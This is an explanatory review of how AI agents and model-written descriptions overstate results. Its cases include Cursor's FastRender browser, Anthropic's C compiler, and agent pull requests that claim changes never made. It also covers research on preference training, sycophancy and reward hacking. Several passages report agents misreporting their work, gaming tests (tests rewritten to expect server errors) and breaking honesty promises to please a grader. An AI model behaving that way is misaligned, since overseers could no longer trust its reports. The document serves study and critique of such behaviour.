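Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared a critic's judgements with those of humans. They gave the critic, Claude Opus 5.5, each reported number with its surrounding text and the three closest matches from the agent's files. The critic accepted almost all the properly sourced numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. A program that compared the words around a number with the labels in the result files accepted only seven of the 53 unsupported numbers, but it could confirm only about a third of the properly sourced ones, after adjustment for sampling. On results that hadn't been used to tune either method,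 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were correctly sourced. This is good evidence that the two methods work well together for finding misattributed numbers, though neither was designed to judge whether a conclusion is too broad.

To test whether an agent's explanation is too broad, Eulig proposes working out what it predicts under a condition the agent didn't use to justify it, then comparing that prediction with data. For example, if electron light is always more spread out, it should be more spread out at 25 metres too. This check flagged four of the seven faulty explanations, and recalculating the early-photon measure flagged the other three. But Eulig designed both checks after identifying the seven cases, so these results don't show how many new cases the checks would catch.

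The five-step prompt in the same study comes closest to a controlled test. Three of the five Claude agents gave contradicted explanations without the prompt, and none of the five did with it. If the prompt made no difference, chance alone would put all three cases in the group without the prompt about one time in twelve. The prompt also told agents to test at 10, 20 and 25 metres, so the required distances could explain any improvement. The two Gemini models did worse with the five steps. Both runs with the steps met Eulig's definition of a correct result with a wrong explanation, while neither run with the open question did.

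*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, a simulated research community whose prompts address overclaiming directly. Six agents run experiments and publish papers for each other. Every 50 rounds, an agent must stop and review its work from the viewpoint of an outside human expert. GPT-5.5 writes this review even if another model normally runs the agent, and the system picks the review's topic at random from a list.

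The "Overclaiming" prompt asks whether the agent read too much into its experiments, "for example by claiming that an entire method class is ineffective" after a single run, and how to avoid such claims. As the example shows, negative results can be oversold too. An agent that declares an approach hopeless after one failure may stop other agents from trying it.

Du and Chung ran Station with and without these reviews, three times each, on one research task. They divided a published paper's findings into 11 parts and counted how many the agents rediscovered. The share fell from 75.8% with the reviews to 57.9% without them. But the runs without reviews also lacked a supervising agent that kept the others from changing direction too early, so the drop can't be credited to the reviews alone. Du and Chung also didn't count how often the agents overclaimed.

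Many agents may never have seen the overclaiming prompt. Most agents last at most 150 rounds, which allows about three reviews, and the list has at least nine topics. If each topic is equally likely, an agent with three reviews has at most a 30% chance of getting that prompt:

1 − (8/9)³ ≈ 0.30.

To test whether the prompt works, someone would need to give it to one group of agents but not another, then compare each group's conclusions with its logs.

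## How generated descriptions of software promise more than the code does

A software demonstration usually follows one path through a program. Someone opens a page that is known to work, on a computer that already has the right libraries, and records the screen. The description implies that many more paths work, just as calling the parser "general" and "production-ready" implied that it worked on far more than the forty files it was tested on. A demonstration also can't show whether the code was written "from scratch." Few visitors will read a million lines of code to check, so most rely on the description.

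| Phrase | Evidence it needs | What authors often offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| "It works" | A named version that a stranger can build, and a list of what it does with ordinary inputs | A screenshot or video |
| "From scratch" | A list of all outside code, including copied code, and what each piece does | A line count |
| "General-purpose" | Tests on varied inputs that the author did not choose | A few chosen examples |
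| "Production-ready" | Use under real load, recovery from bad input, a security review, and someone to maintain it | Passing tests |
| "Drop-in replacement" | Existing projects that run unchanged, at a similar speed, after the swap | One project that ran |
| "Up to 100 times faster" | Typical and worst timings on stated tasks | The best timing |
| "Correct" | A proof, or agreement with an independent program on a large set of inputs | No crashes |

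Very little software meets the last standard. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes close. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, and CompCert's developers have proved, with machine assistance, that its translations behave as the source code specifies. They still say only that it accepts most of the C 99 standard, "with some exceptions".

Speed claims are often looser. The developer of coregex, a text-matching library for the Go language, advertised it as "up to 3-3000x+ faster" than Go's own. On the programming forum Hacker News, the programmer Ben Hoyt wrote that this advantage did not hold up in his own benchmarks, and that another user had found the library slower than Go's. Other commenters noted that "up to" followed by a plus sign allows any speed at all. Hoyt objected to how the developer had presented the library, not to the use of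 AI.

### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, presented FastRender, a web browser written by a large group of agents. In the post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the engineer Wilson Lin described the goal as "building a web browser from scratch". The agents had run for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. Lin included images of the browser's output and a link to the code, but no instructions for building the browser and no statement that it worked. The post was mainly about coordinating agents, and Lin concluded that hundreds of them could make "real progress on ambitious projects".

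Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, went further on X. According to the text copied into pavlov's thread, Truell wrote "We built a browser" and said it had over three million lines. He described its rendering engine, the part that turns a page's code into a picture, as "from-scratch", and listed HTML parsing, layout and "a custom JS VM" (a program that runs the JavaScript in web pages). He also wrote that the browser "kind of works" and was very far from matching the engines behind Safari and Chrome, but that simple websites rendered "quickly and largely correctly".

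Truell wrote in the post that "it" ran uninterrupted for a week, presumably meaning the agents. The post had over 6 million views, according to Goldman's (2026) *Fortune* article, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. In the article's headline, the agents "build and run a web browser for a week".

People who downloaded the code couldn't build it. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported 34 compiler errors. The developer then checked the last 100 commits (saved sets of changes), all of which failed. The project's automated checks on GitHub were failing too.

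From this, embedding-shapes concluded that the browser "seemingly" had never been able to build, but 100 commits are too few to show that. The project had nearly 30,000, so the check covered about 0.3% of its history. At the agents' peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits would take six minutes. Another developer got the browser to run after about two hours of repairs, and a commenter who had pieced together several discussions believed it had compiled about an hour before Cursor's post. The failed builds are good evidence that visitors couldn't use the code Cursor had linked to, but not that the images were fake, as some commenters suspected.

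The Hacker News user nindalf also disputed the claim that the engine was "from-scratch", citing the project's list of dependencies, the outside components that a program relies on. The list included HTML and CSS parsers from Servo, an existing open-source browser, and a link to QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. nindalf described FastRender as Servo "with extra steps", and pavlov called it a non-functional wrapper for Servo.

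These criticisms also went too far, because a list of dependencies doesn't show how much a program relies on each one. A commenter who had looked at the code reported that FastRender used Servo's components for splitting HTML into tags and text, matching CSS rules to parts of a page, and some low-level structures. The developer of Taffy, a layout library, confirmed that FastRender used it for two modern layout methods, while the code for older methods seemed to be custom.

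### The engineer's explanation and Willison's test

Lin replied on Hacker News, under the name wilsonzlin, that the system sometimes left the code incomplete before repairing it, and that the code was in this state when the post appeared. He had since added a version with the build problems fixed. In a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, he explained that requiring every commit to be correct had slowed the agents badly, so Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors. He suggested that such a project needs a separate, clean version for release. This explains why a given commit might fail, but not why Cursor linked to the code without identifying a version that worked.

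Lin attributed the outside components to an oversight. Cursor had told the agents to build from scratch but hadn't told them which libraries to avoid. Posting as wilsonzlin, he proposed a looser standard, that a browser could still count as "from scratch" if other major browsers also use its outside components. That definition may be sensible, but readers of the original claim couldn't have known it. He also disclosed that the custom JavaScript engine was being developed in a copy of his earlier parser project.

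On 19 January, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that he had followed the new build instructions and got a working browser window. His post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, has the same title as Lin's. Google's homepage looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon. His blog was legible, though one quotation mark appeared several times. Willison called the results very impressive and took the glitches as a sign that the agents hadn't just wrapped an existing engine.

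Four days later, Willison (2026) published *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, highlights of an interview. Wikipedia and CNN were usable in FastRender but a little slow. JavaScript didn't run because an agent had switched it off while others were still writing the JavaScript engine. Another agent had brought in QuickJS as a stopgap because that engine was unfinished.

### What was false, implied or unsupported

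Truell's post contained at least one false statement. The engine's HTML parsing was not written from scratch, since a Servo component did at least part of it, and some of its layout wasn't either. The code did contain a "custom JS VM", but the post listed this among the browser's features, and people who managed to run the browser found that it didn't execute JavaScript.

Lin's post implied that the browser worked, although embedding-shapes acknowledged that it never stated this. A reader who sees images of rendered pages, a link to the code and a remark about how hard browsers are to build will probably assume that the linked code can produce the images.

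Other claims merely lacked support when Cursor made them. Truell gave no websites, timings or version to support "quickly and largely correctly". Willison's test later supported "largely correctly" for two pages. But the developer who had repaired the code reportedly found that some pages took a minute to load, which counts against "quickly".

The claim of "real progress" had the same problem. Lin's post supported it with counts of lines and agents, which measure activity. Agents would also have produced lines of code under an earlier arrangement the post describes, in which they avoided hard tasks and made small changes for long periods "without progress".

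Some commenters defended the experiment by saying that its purpose was to study agents and the browser was only a convenient target. Lin told Willison much the same, and said that Cursor never intended the browser to be usable. This is a good answer to anyone who expected a rival to Chrome, but it doesn't support the claim about progress. Lin also said that Cursor used the browser to measure the system's progress, and the browser is a poor measure of that if nobody can build it.

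In February, Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* dropped the qualifications and referred customers to the earlier work on "how Cursor built a web browser".

### One person and one agent

The hype around FastRender annoyed the developer embedding-shape enough to build a browser in reply. According to *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, the rules allowed three days of work and the use of common operating-system libraries, but no third-party Rust libraries. The browser had to run on Windows, macOS and Linux's X11 display system, and render "some websites". It had about 20,000 lines of code, and the developer published the source with ready-built copies.

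Willison (2026) opened his blog in the browser described in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* and found everything in the right place except for one missing image. The project's title uses "from scratch", but readers can see from its rules what the phrase leaves out. The claim about "some websites" is also narrow enough for a single afternoon of testing to support.

FastRender had about 80 times as many lines of code as the single-agent project. The comparison shows that a large amount of code is weak evidence of a capable browser. It doesn't show that FastRender was 80 times less efficient, because the two projects had different aims and a skilled developer directed the single agent throughout.

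### Anthropic's C compiler

A few weeks after Cursor's post, Anthropic announced a C compiler that 16 agents had written for just under $20,000. Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three processor families and compile several other large projects, and that it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Carlini followed these results with a list of limits:

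- The compiler relied on GCC, a long-established open-source compiler, for a 16-bit part of Linux's startup code on x86 processors.
- Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and the demonstration video used GCC's.
- It couldn't build every project and was "not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler".
- Its output was slower than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off.

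Anthropic also released the full source history, as noted in a review by Modular, an AI software company. This let outsiders check the claims, and *CCC vs GCC* (2026) describes one such test. The compiler processed all 2,844 C files in a standard configuration of Linux 6.9 without an error, but the build failed at the linking stage with about 40,784 errors, which the tester traced to faulty data in the compiler's output. The claim that the compiler "can build Linux" therefore needs a stated configuration, though this failure doesn't refute Carlini's report of a successful build, since the setups may have differed.

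The same tester used the compiler to build SQLite, a widely used database. The database gave correct answers but took 2 hours and 6 minutes to finish a benchmark that took 10.3 seconds with unoptimised GCC, about 737 times slower. A single query accounted for 7,432 seconds, or about 98% of the total, and without it the slowdown would be roughly 10 to 20 times. Carlini had disclosed that the output was inefficient, but "not very efficient" gives readers little idea of how slow the result could be.

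The project's README, *Claude's C Compiler*, was less carefully worded than the announcement. Claude wrote all of it except one paragraph. The generated text mentions no bugs and describes an assembler and a linker "implemented from scratch" and a compiler that needs no external tools. Claude kept changing the code after the announcement, so this text may describe a later version. The human-written paragraph advises people not to use the code and warns that "None of it has been validated for correctness." Taken literally, that warning is too strong, because the compiler had passed many tests.

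The README's example also failed. Within hours of the release, a user reported that the "hello world" program, traditionally the first one people try, didn't compile on new installations of Fedora or Ubuntu. The compiler was looking for some standard files in the wrong places, a fault that can go unnoticed when an example is tested only on its author's computer.

### Pull requests that describe missing changes

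Famous projects attract close inspection, but most generated descriptions concern small changes. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents, all in projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub. They scored how well each description matched the code changes:

*s* = 0.3*s*ₛ + 0.4*s*_f + 0.3*s*ₜ.

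Here *s*ₛ measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change, *s*_f whether the kinds of files it mentions really changed, and *s*ₜ whether its language fits the type of task. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch.

By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a serious mismatch. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to check the score. About 74% of the ones it had flagged were real mismatches, and it had found only 55% of the real mismatches. If the same proportions held for the whole set, there would be about 550 mismatches, or 2.4%. This is only a rough correction, because the hand-labelled sample wasn't a simple random one.

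Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or clearly mismatched pull request descriptions into eight types. Of these mismatched descriptions, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent hadn't made, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or incomplete. Some of the 45.4% may be unfinished work rather than false reports, since the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

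Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches between description and code, and 80.0% of the others. Much of that gap comes from Copilot, because maintainers accepted only 3.4% of its mismatched pull requests. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates calculated from the study's figures are about 62% and 82%. The association between mismatches and rejection remained after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. However, maintainers may have rejected many of the mismatched pull requests because the work was incomplete, regardless of the description.

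The score doesn't measure overselling. A description of a change that doesn't exist is an error or a fabrication, and one that omits changes promises too little. The score also doesn't measure whether a real change does what the description promises. An agent could edit a parser and its tests, write that the parser now handles every version of a format, and score high on all three parts even if that claim is false.

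### Why two other studies found a good match

In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared 24,014 pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. They counted how many words each description shared with the changed code, and used language models trained on code to measure how close the two were in meaning. The agents' descriptions matched slightly better on every measure, averaging 0.94 on one measure of meaning against 0.93 for people's.

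The study covered only pull requests that maintainers had merged, which excludes many of the worst cases. In Gong and colleagues' data, 1.7% of all pull requests had serious mismatches, but only about 0.6% of accepted ones did. Similarity in meaning is also an imprecise test, because "handles version 2 files" and "handles all files" are similar sentences, and both resemble the code of a file parser. When Gong and colleagues tried a similarity model of this general kind, it flagged 60% of pull requests as mismatched, and only about 8% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were correct.

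Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents described individual commits better than people, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68. People were slightly better at summarising a whole pull request, at 0.88 against 0.86. But the second score compares the description with the commit messages rather than the code, so it can still be high when an agent claims in both places a change that the code lacks. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their measures may not capture factual correctness.

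The three studies are therefore compatible. Agents' descriptions usually concern the right code, but a small share claim changes that the code doesn't contain. None of the three measured how often descriptions overstate what real changes do. All three used the same dataset, whose agent pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so their findings may not apply to the agents of late 2026.

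### Testing a README's claim

A reader can check many software claims without reading all the code. The first step is to build the program on a clean computer, using only the README's instructions and the version the author recommends. This would have exposed FastRender's errors and the C compiler's failed example. If the build fails, the reader should try an earlier release before concluding that the program never worked.

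The next step is to run the software on inputs that its author didn't choose. Willison used his own blog, and the compiler's tester used SQLite. A reader can check more systematically by borrowing another project's tests. The documentation for turbohtml, an HTML library, describes how its developer ran it through the test suites of existing libraries in several languages to compare their behaviour.

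The inputs should also change, so that the output has to change with them. One developer in pavlov's thread had Claude write a program to monitor a backup power supply. The dashboard looked right, but the voltage it showed stayed the same to the decimal place for three hours. Whenever the program failed to read the device, it returned sample data from the developer's instructions.

A reader can test a claim that software was written "from scratch" by looking at the list of dependencies, searching for copied code, and finding out which parts the program actually calls. It also helps to check the settings, because a feature can be in the code but switched off, as FastRender's JavaScript engine was.

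Finally, the reader should check what the tests require. Another developer in the thread had asked a colleague to fix the failing tests in an AI-generated pull request. In several places, the revised tests expected status code 500, a server error, instead of 200, success, so the program could pass them while returning errors.

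## Why models and authors overstate

Authors overstated results in clinical trial reports and press releases long before they could use AI models, so an explanation has to cover people as well as models. Researchers have proposed several causes and tested some of them experimentally, but the others are still only plausible.

### Training text with few failures

Papers, product pages and READMEs mostly describe things that worked. A language model learns from this text, so it may describe its own work as a success whatever the results.

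GPT-5 gave the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke the key step in solving a problem Paul Erdős had posed about sets of whole numbers. They described the work in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of reports by researchers who had tried OpenAI's model. But they also found that models have trouble with the "negative space" of mathematics. A model suggests a plausible strategy, misses an "obvious" example that blocks it, and is "overly confident in the power of existing methods". Sawhney and Sellke weren't surprised, because mathematicians don't systematically record why a problem is out of reach or why the obvious approach fails. This is an expert observation with a possible explanation, which they didn't test.

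Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to put numbers on the missing failures with a "null result gap":

Δ = (share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful) − (share that hold up).

For psychology, Chauhan takes the first share as 92% and the second as 36%, the proportion of 100 studies that other researchers managed to replicate. That gives Δ = 0.56. Chauhan then estimates how much an AI research system would amplify the gap when it retrieves papers, writes about them and evaluates the result:

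1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18.

The gap is a rough estimate from real data, but the three multipliers are assumptions. Chauhan bases the 1.3 multiplier for writing partly on Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that models broaden claims in summaries. The calculation therefore assumes that models overstate, so it can't be evidence about why they do.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes testing whether models inherit the bias of the literature by giving them the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking how likely each was to succeed. Too much optimism about the trials that failed may be a sign of inherited bias, but the models could also be optimistic for other reasons, or remember the published outcomes. The paper also proposes testing whether structured records of failure correct the bias, which would come closer to isolating the cause.

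### What preference training rewards

In preference training, judges usually compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers often use these choices to build a reward model, which predicts how highly the judges would rate an answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. If judges like confident answers and can't easily check them, the training will reward confidence whether or not the evidence supports it.

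A small bias among judges can have a large effect. A common formula for the reward model gives the chance that judges choose answer A over answer B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

where *r* is an answer's reward. Suppose judges choose an overstated answer over an otherwise equal one 60% of the time. The difference in reward is then ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. In an idealised version of the training, each answer's probability grows in proportion to e^(*r*/*β*), where a smaller *β* lets the model move further from its starting behaviour. The odds of an overstated answer are therefore multiplied by 1.5^(1/*β*). A model that begins by overstating 30% of its answers would end at 39% if *β* is 1, and at 96% if *β* is 0.1.

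*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training can increase sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user appears to believe. Training increases agreement when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others. In the paper's computational experiments, such reward differences were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration. The paper is about agreement, but the result may extend to overselling, because a user who asks for a write-up of "our breakthrough" has also expressed a belief.

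*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of preference training. It compares small Llama models before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants for customers who wanted a product with a particular feature. Their information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the question open. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama 3 8B told the customer this product had the feature.

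| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Unknown | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The middle row is the closest to overselling, while the claims in the bottom row are simply false.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had become confused about the facts. Their "Bullshit Index" compares the probability *p* that a model assigns to a statement with whether it asserts the statement (*y* = 1) or denies it (*y* = 0):

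BI = 1 − |correlation of *p* and *y*|.

The index is 0 if the model's claims follow its own probabilities perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training. The model mostly kept its ability to judge the facts, but what it told customers depended less on its judgment.

The study also counted four kinds of misleading language, including empty rhetoric (fluent wording with no substance) and paltering (true statements that leave a false impression). In the shopping test, empty rhetoric rose by 39.8% and paltering by 57.8%. The estimated harm to customers from paltering also nearly doubled after training.

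The use of weasel words, such as "may help in some cases", rose by 26.8%. So preference training made the models more certain but also taught them to use vague qualifiers, which can make a claim hard to refute without making clear where it applies.

These results come from small models and a training objective that made the problem likely. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, each of the four kinds of language rose by only 8% to 10%. An AI judge labelled the material, and people who labelled the same material agreed with each other only slightly. The experiment is good evidence that preference training can cause unsupported claims, but not that every developer's preference training does.

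### Later tests of training

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed one openly documented family of models, Tülu 3, through its training. The base model, which had learned only from text, gave confidently wrong answers to about 0.3% of 22,267 questions. The rate rose to 1.2% after training on example answers, 2.8% after preference training, and 3.8% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

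Later training changed the rate so much that the original text probably isn't the whole explanation, but preference training accounted for slightly less than half of the rise. The comparison is also imperfect because a base model may spread its probability over many ways to continue a text, and so seem less confident than it would in conversation. The results also concern wrong answers rather than claims that are too broad.

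*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examined citations, which make claims look well supported. A simple stand-in for a reward model scored the output of post-trained models (base models that have been trained further) above that of base models in about 86% of 3,600 pairs. When the two texts had the same number of citations, the difference nearly vanished, with 856 of 904 pairs tied. The stand-in had evidently learned to reward the number of citations, which doesn't show whether the cited work supports the claim. No developer has used this stand-in as a reward model, so the result shows how the problem could arise but not how often it does.

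Preference training can also reward a show of restraint. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the phrase "rather than", which authors use to say what their work does not do. It appeared seven times as often in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. The judges behind public preference data favoured answers with the phrase, open reward models gave it higher scores, and instructing models to be honest made them use it more. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that a disclaimer looks good in a single answer, but judges who compare single answers never see how tiresome it becomes over a whole paper. They tested the judges' preference but only conjecture that it contributed to the rise.

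Trehan and Chopra's suggestion that preference training made their research agents too optimistic is also untested. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a related question about reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's work. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others stated the reverse.

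The copies then faced coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's behaviour depend more on what the documents said the grader rewarded. The study didn't examine write-ups, so it doesn't show that models overstate their results to get a better grade. Whether they do would also depend on whether the grader rewards overstatement.

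### Reviewers and confident wording

In *Style Over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers reward confident wording. They chose 504 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. They instructed Claude Opus 5 to rewrite each paper in a confident version and a hedged version without changing the scientific content. Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10.

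| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher (%) | Hedged version scored higher (%) | Average scores, confident and hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 3.6, 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 4.6, 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 4.7, 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52 | 9 | 7.2, 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36 | 10 | 8.0, 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55 | 19 | 6.1, 5.3 |

Every model favoured the confident versions, which won between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the hedged ones, with the remaining pairs tied. Average scores differed by 0.1 to 0.8 points. For most of the models, this is no more than the typical variation between repeated reviews of the same paper, but even a small shift matters near the threshold for acceptance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers, and only the hedged version of 2.8%. Its scores for the original papers were also the closest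 to those of human reviewers, so agreeing with people doesn't protect a model from this bias.

The effect came mostly from the hedges rather than from boosters, words like "clearly". The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added hedges to the confident versions, scores fell for all three models they tested. Removing boosters had a significant effect on only one of them. Only two of the six reviewers scored the confident versions significantly higher than the original papers.

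The rewrites kept the experiments and numbers the same, but they may not have held the science fixed, because certainty is part of a claim. A reviewer might reasonably mark down a paper that expresses doubt about a well-supported result. If the reviewers were doing this, they should have favoured confidence less in weaker papers. But five of the six significantly favoured the confident versions even among the rejected papers.

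These results seem to conflict with Liao and colleagues' study, in which AI reviewers gave higher scores to defensive writing, but the kinds of caution were different. A hedged version spreads words like "appears" throughout a paper, while a defensive sentence can state firmly that a result doesn't extend to other cases. AI reviewers may penalise hedging and reward defensive sentences, though nobody seems to have tested both on the same papers.

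The experiment shows that wording affects AI reviewers' scores, but not that the scores cause overselling. For that to happen, authors would have to revise their papers to raise the scores, or developers would have to train models on those scores. Authors could raise their scores this way, since *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found AI review scores "trivially gameable".

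### The falling cost of polished prose

Polished writing used to take time, which gave readers a rough indication of how much care had gone into a paper. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this indication has become unreliable. The researchers analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They identified papers probably written with a model's help by comparing the words in each abstract with those in human-written abstracts and in versions rewritten by GPT-3.5.

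After authors began to use language models, their output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to similar authors who didn't. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increases, between 43.0% and 89.3%. Many of them write in a second language, so some of the gain may be sound research that used to be harder to write up.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet objected that part of the rise could come from how the study dated the start of model use. It used the first month in which an author's abstract was flagged as model-assisted. The month before that contained no flagged paper, by definition, so it tends to be a month with few papers of any kind. Later months look productive in comparison, even if the model had no effect. If a detector flags a share *p* of papers at random, this alone produces an apparent increase of

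1/(1 − *p*) − 1,

or about 17% at the detector's actual rate of 14.7%.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the problem was real but argued that it didn't explain the whole rise. They identified model users in 2023 and compared those users' output in early 2024 with early 2022. They found an increase of 17% or 25%, depending on how strictly they defined model use, and a more conservative comparison gave about 7%. The increase is probably real but smaller than the original figures suggest, and none of these estimates shows that the models caused it.

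Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of writing by the length of sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a proxy for quality. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of model use, but less likely if they did. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. In *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, de Vaan said that a model's complex prose can end up "making something not as great look really good".

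Promotional language is closer to overselling than complex writing is, since a paper with long sentences can still state its limits. Promotional language showed the same reversal, which is some evidence against the idea that authors are rewarded for hype, at least when people make the decision. But authors with weaker results may also rely more on models, so the study can't show what would happen if an author toned down a particular paper.

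Models make prose easier to produce, which makes broad claims easier to present well and adds to the number of papers that reviewers must check, though it gives a model no reason to broaden a claim. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) argues that competent-looking text now takes far less effort for reviewers as well as authors, and cites an estimate that models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of reviews at recent AI conferences. If authors and reviewers both rely on models, an inflated claim may pass through writing and review without anyone comparing it with the evidence.

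### What authors want and what they can check

A broad claim can bring an author readers, users, funding or a job, and a model's praise makes the claim easier to believe. Cursor's browser announcement drew a large audience, but a narrower claim might have drawn just as much attention. None of the experiments above varied what an author stood to gain.

Authors can reject a model's overstatement only if they recognise it. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers reports that when he gave GPT-5 Pro reasonably precise ideas, it explained why they couldn't work. When he offered sketchier ideas, models told him the ideas worked and supplied details that failed under close scrutiny. Gowers noticed the faults, but someone newer to the subject is less likely to notice them and more likely to have sketchy ideas in the first place. Newcomers may therefore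 be the least likely to get an honest assessment, even though they need it most.

Knowing the subject isn't always enough. The same collection describes how Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many checks a certain kind of code needs if it must avoid patterns built from a network of *n* points. The model kept answering that it was about *n*, citing faulty arguments and an invented forum post. When they challenged it, it produced a correct proof that at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction that needs exactly that many, and were excited to have solved a problem they had wondered about for years.

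They soon learned that another mathematician, Noga Alon, had published the result nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound. They had been able to reject the model's bad arguments, but its good one led them to think the result was new. A paper written then could have oversold the result's importance even if its mathematics was flawless.

Trehan and Chopra similarly warn that the person supervising an agent needs enough expertise to reject its simplified solutions. These accounts give good reason to think expertise matters, but they are case reports. A proper test would give the same flattering draft to experts and newcomers and compare the claims each group removed.

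### Which causes allow models to differ

If published text underreports failures, every model that learns from it should tend to overstate, at least before later training changes its behaviour. The ease of producing prose and the rewards for attracting attention should also have much the same effect whichever model an author uses, because they influence the author directly.

These shared causes can't easily explain why models behave so differently on the same task. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, some models' summaries were about as broad as the abstracts, while others were much broader. GPT-6 Astra retracts authors' claims when it writes defensively. Differences in size or training text may account for some of this variation, but preference training and reinforcement learning can explain both increases and decreases in overstatement, because their effect depends on what the judge or grader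 rewards. In the earlier calculation, with *β* at 0.1, the share of overstated answers would fall from 30% to less than 1% if judges chose the overstated answer only 40% of the time.

A developer could test this explanation by training some copies of a base model with judges who see only the finished write-up, and other copies with judges who also see the logs. If the judges are responsible, the copies should differ in how much they overstate the same results. Outsiders could run the experiment on open models, but Zamaraeva and colleagues point out that explaining the habits of Claude or GPT will take people who know how those models were trained.

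## How reviewers test a claim's breadth

Reviewers can challenge an overly broad claim without knowing why its author made it. This is a central part of reviewing for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers decide whether "accurate and convincing evidence" supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. The evidence matters most, and when a claim goes beyond it, the authors can run more experiments or narrow the claim.

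Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) tells reviewers not to reject a paper because its method isn't novel enough or doesn't beat the best score on a benchmark. An author whose method works on one dataset can therefore claim only that, without risking rejection because the paper sounds less important. The journal recognises importance separately, through certifications such as "Featured" and "Outstanding".

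Each TMLR reviewer answers yes or no on whether the evidence supports the claims, explains the answer and lists changes, marking those critical for acceptance. TMLR publishes the reviews and the authors' replies once all reviews are in, so readers can see which claims the reviewers questioned. In its acceptance criteria, TMLR mentions AI authorship only in connection with readers' interest. It considers a paper produced with little or no human involvement unlikely to meet that criterion, at least with current AI systems.

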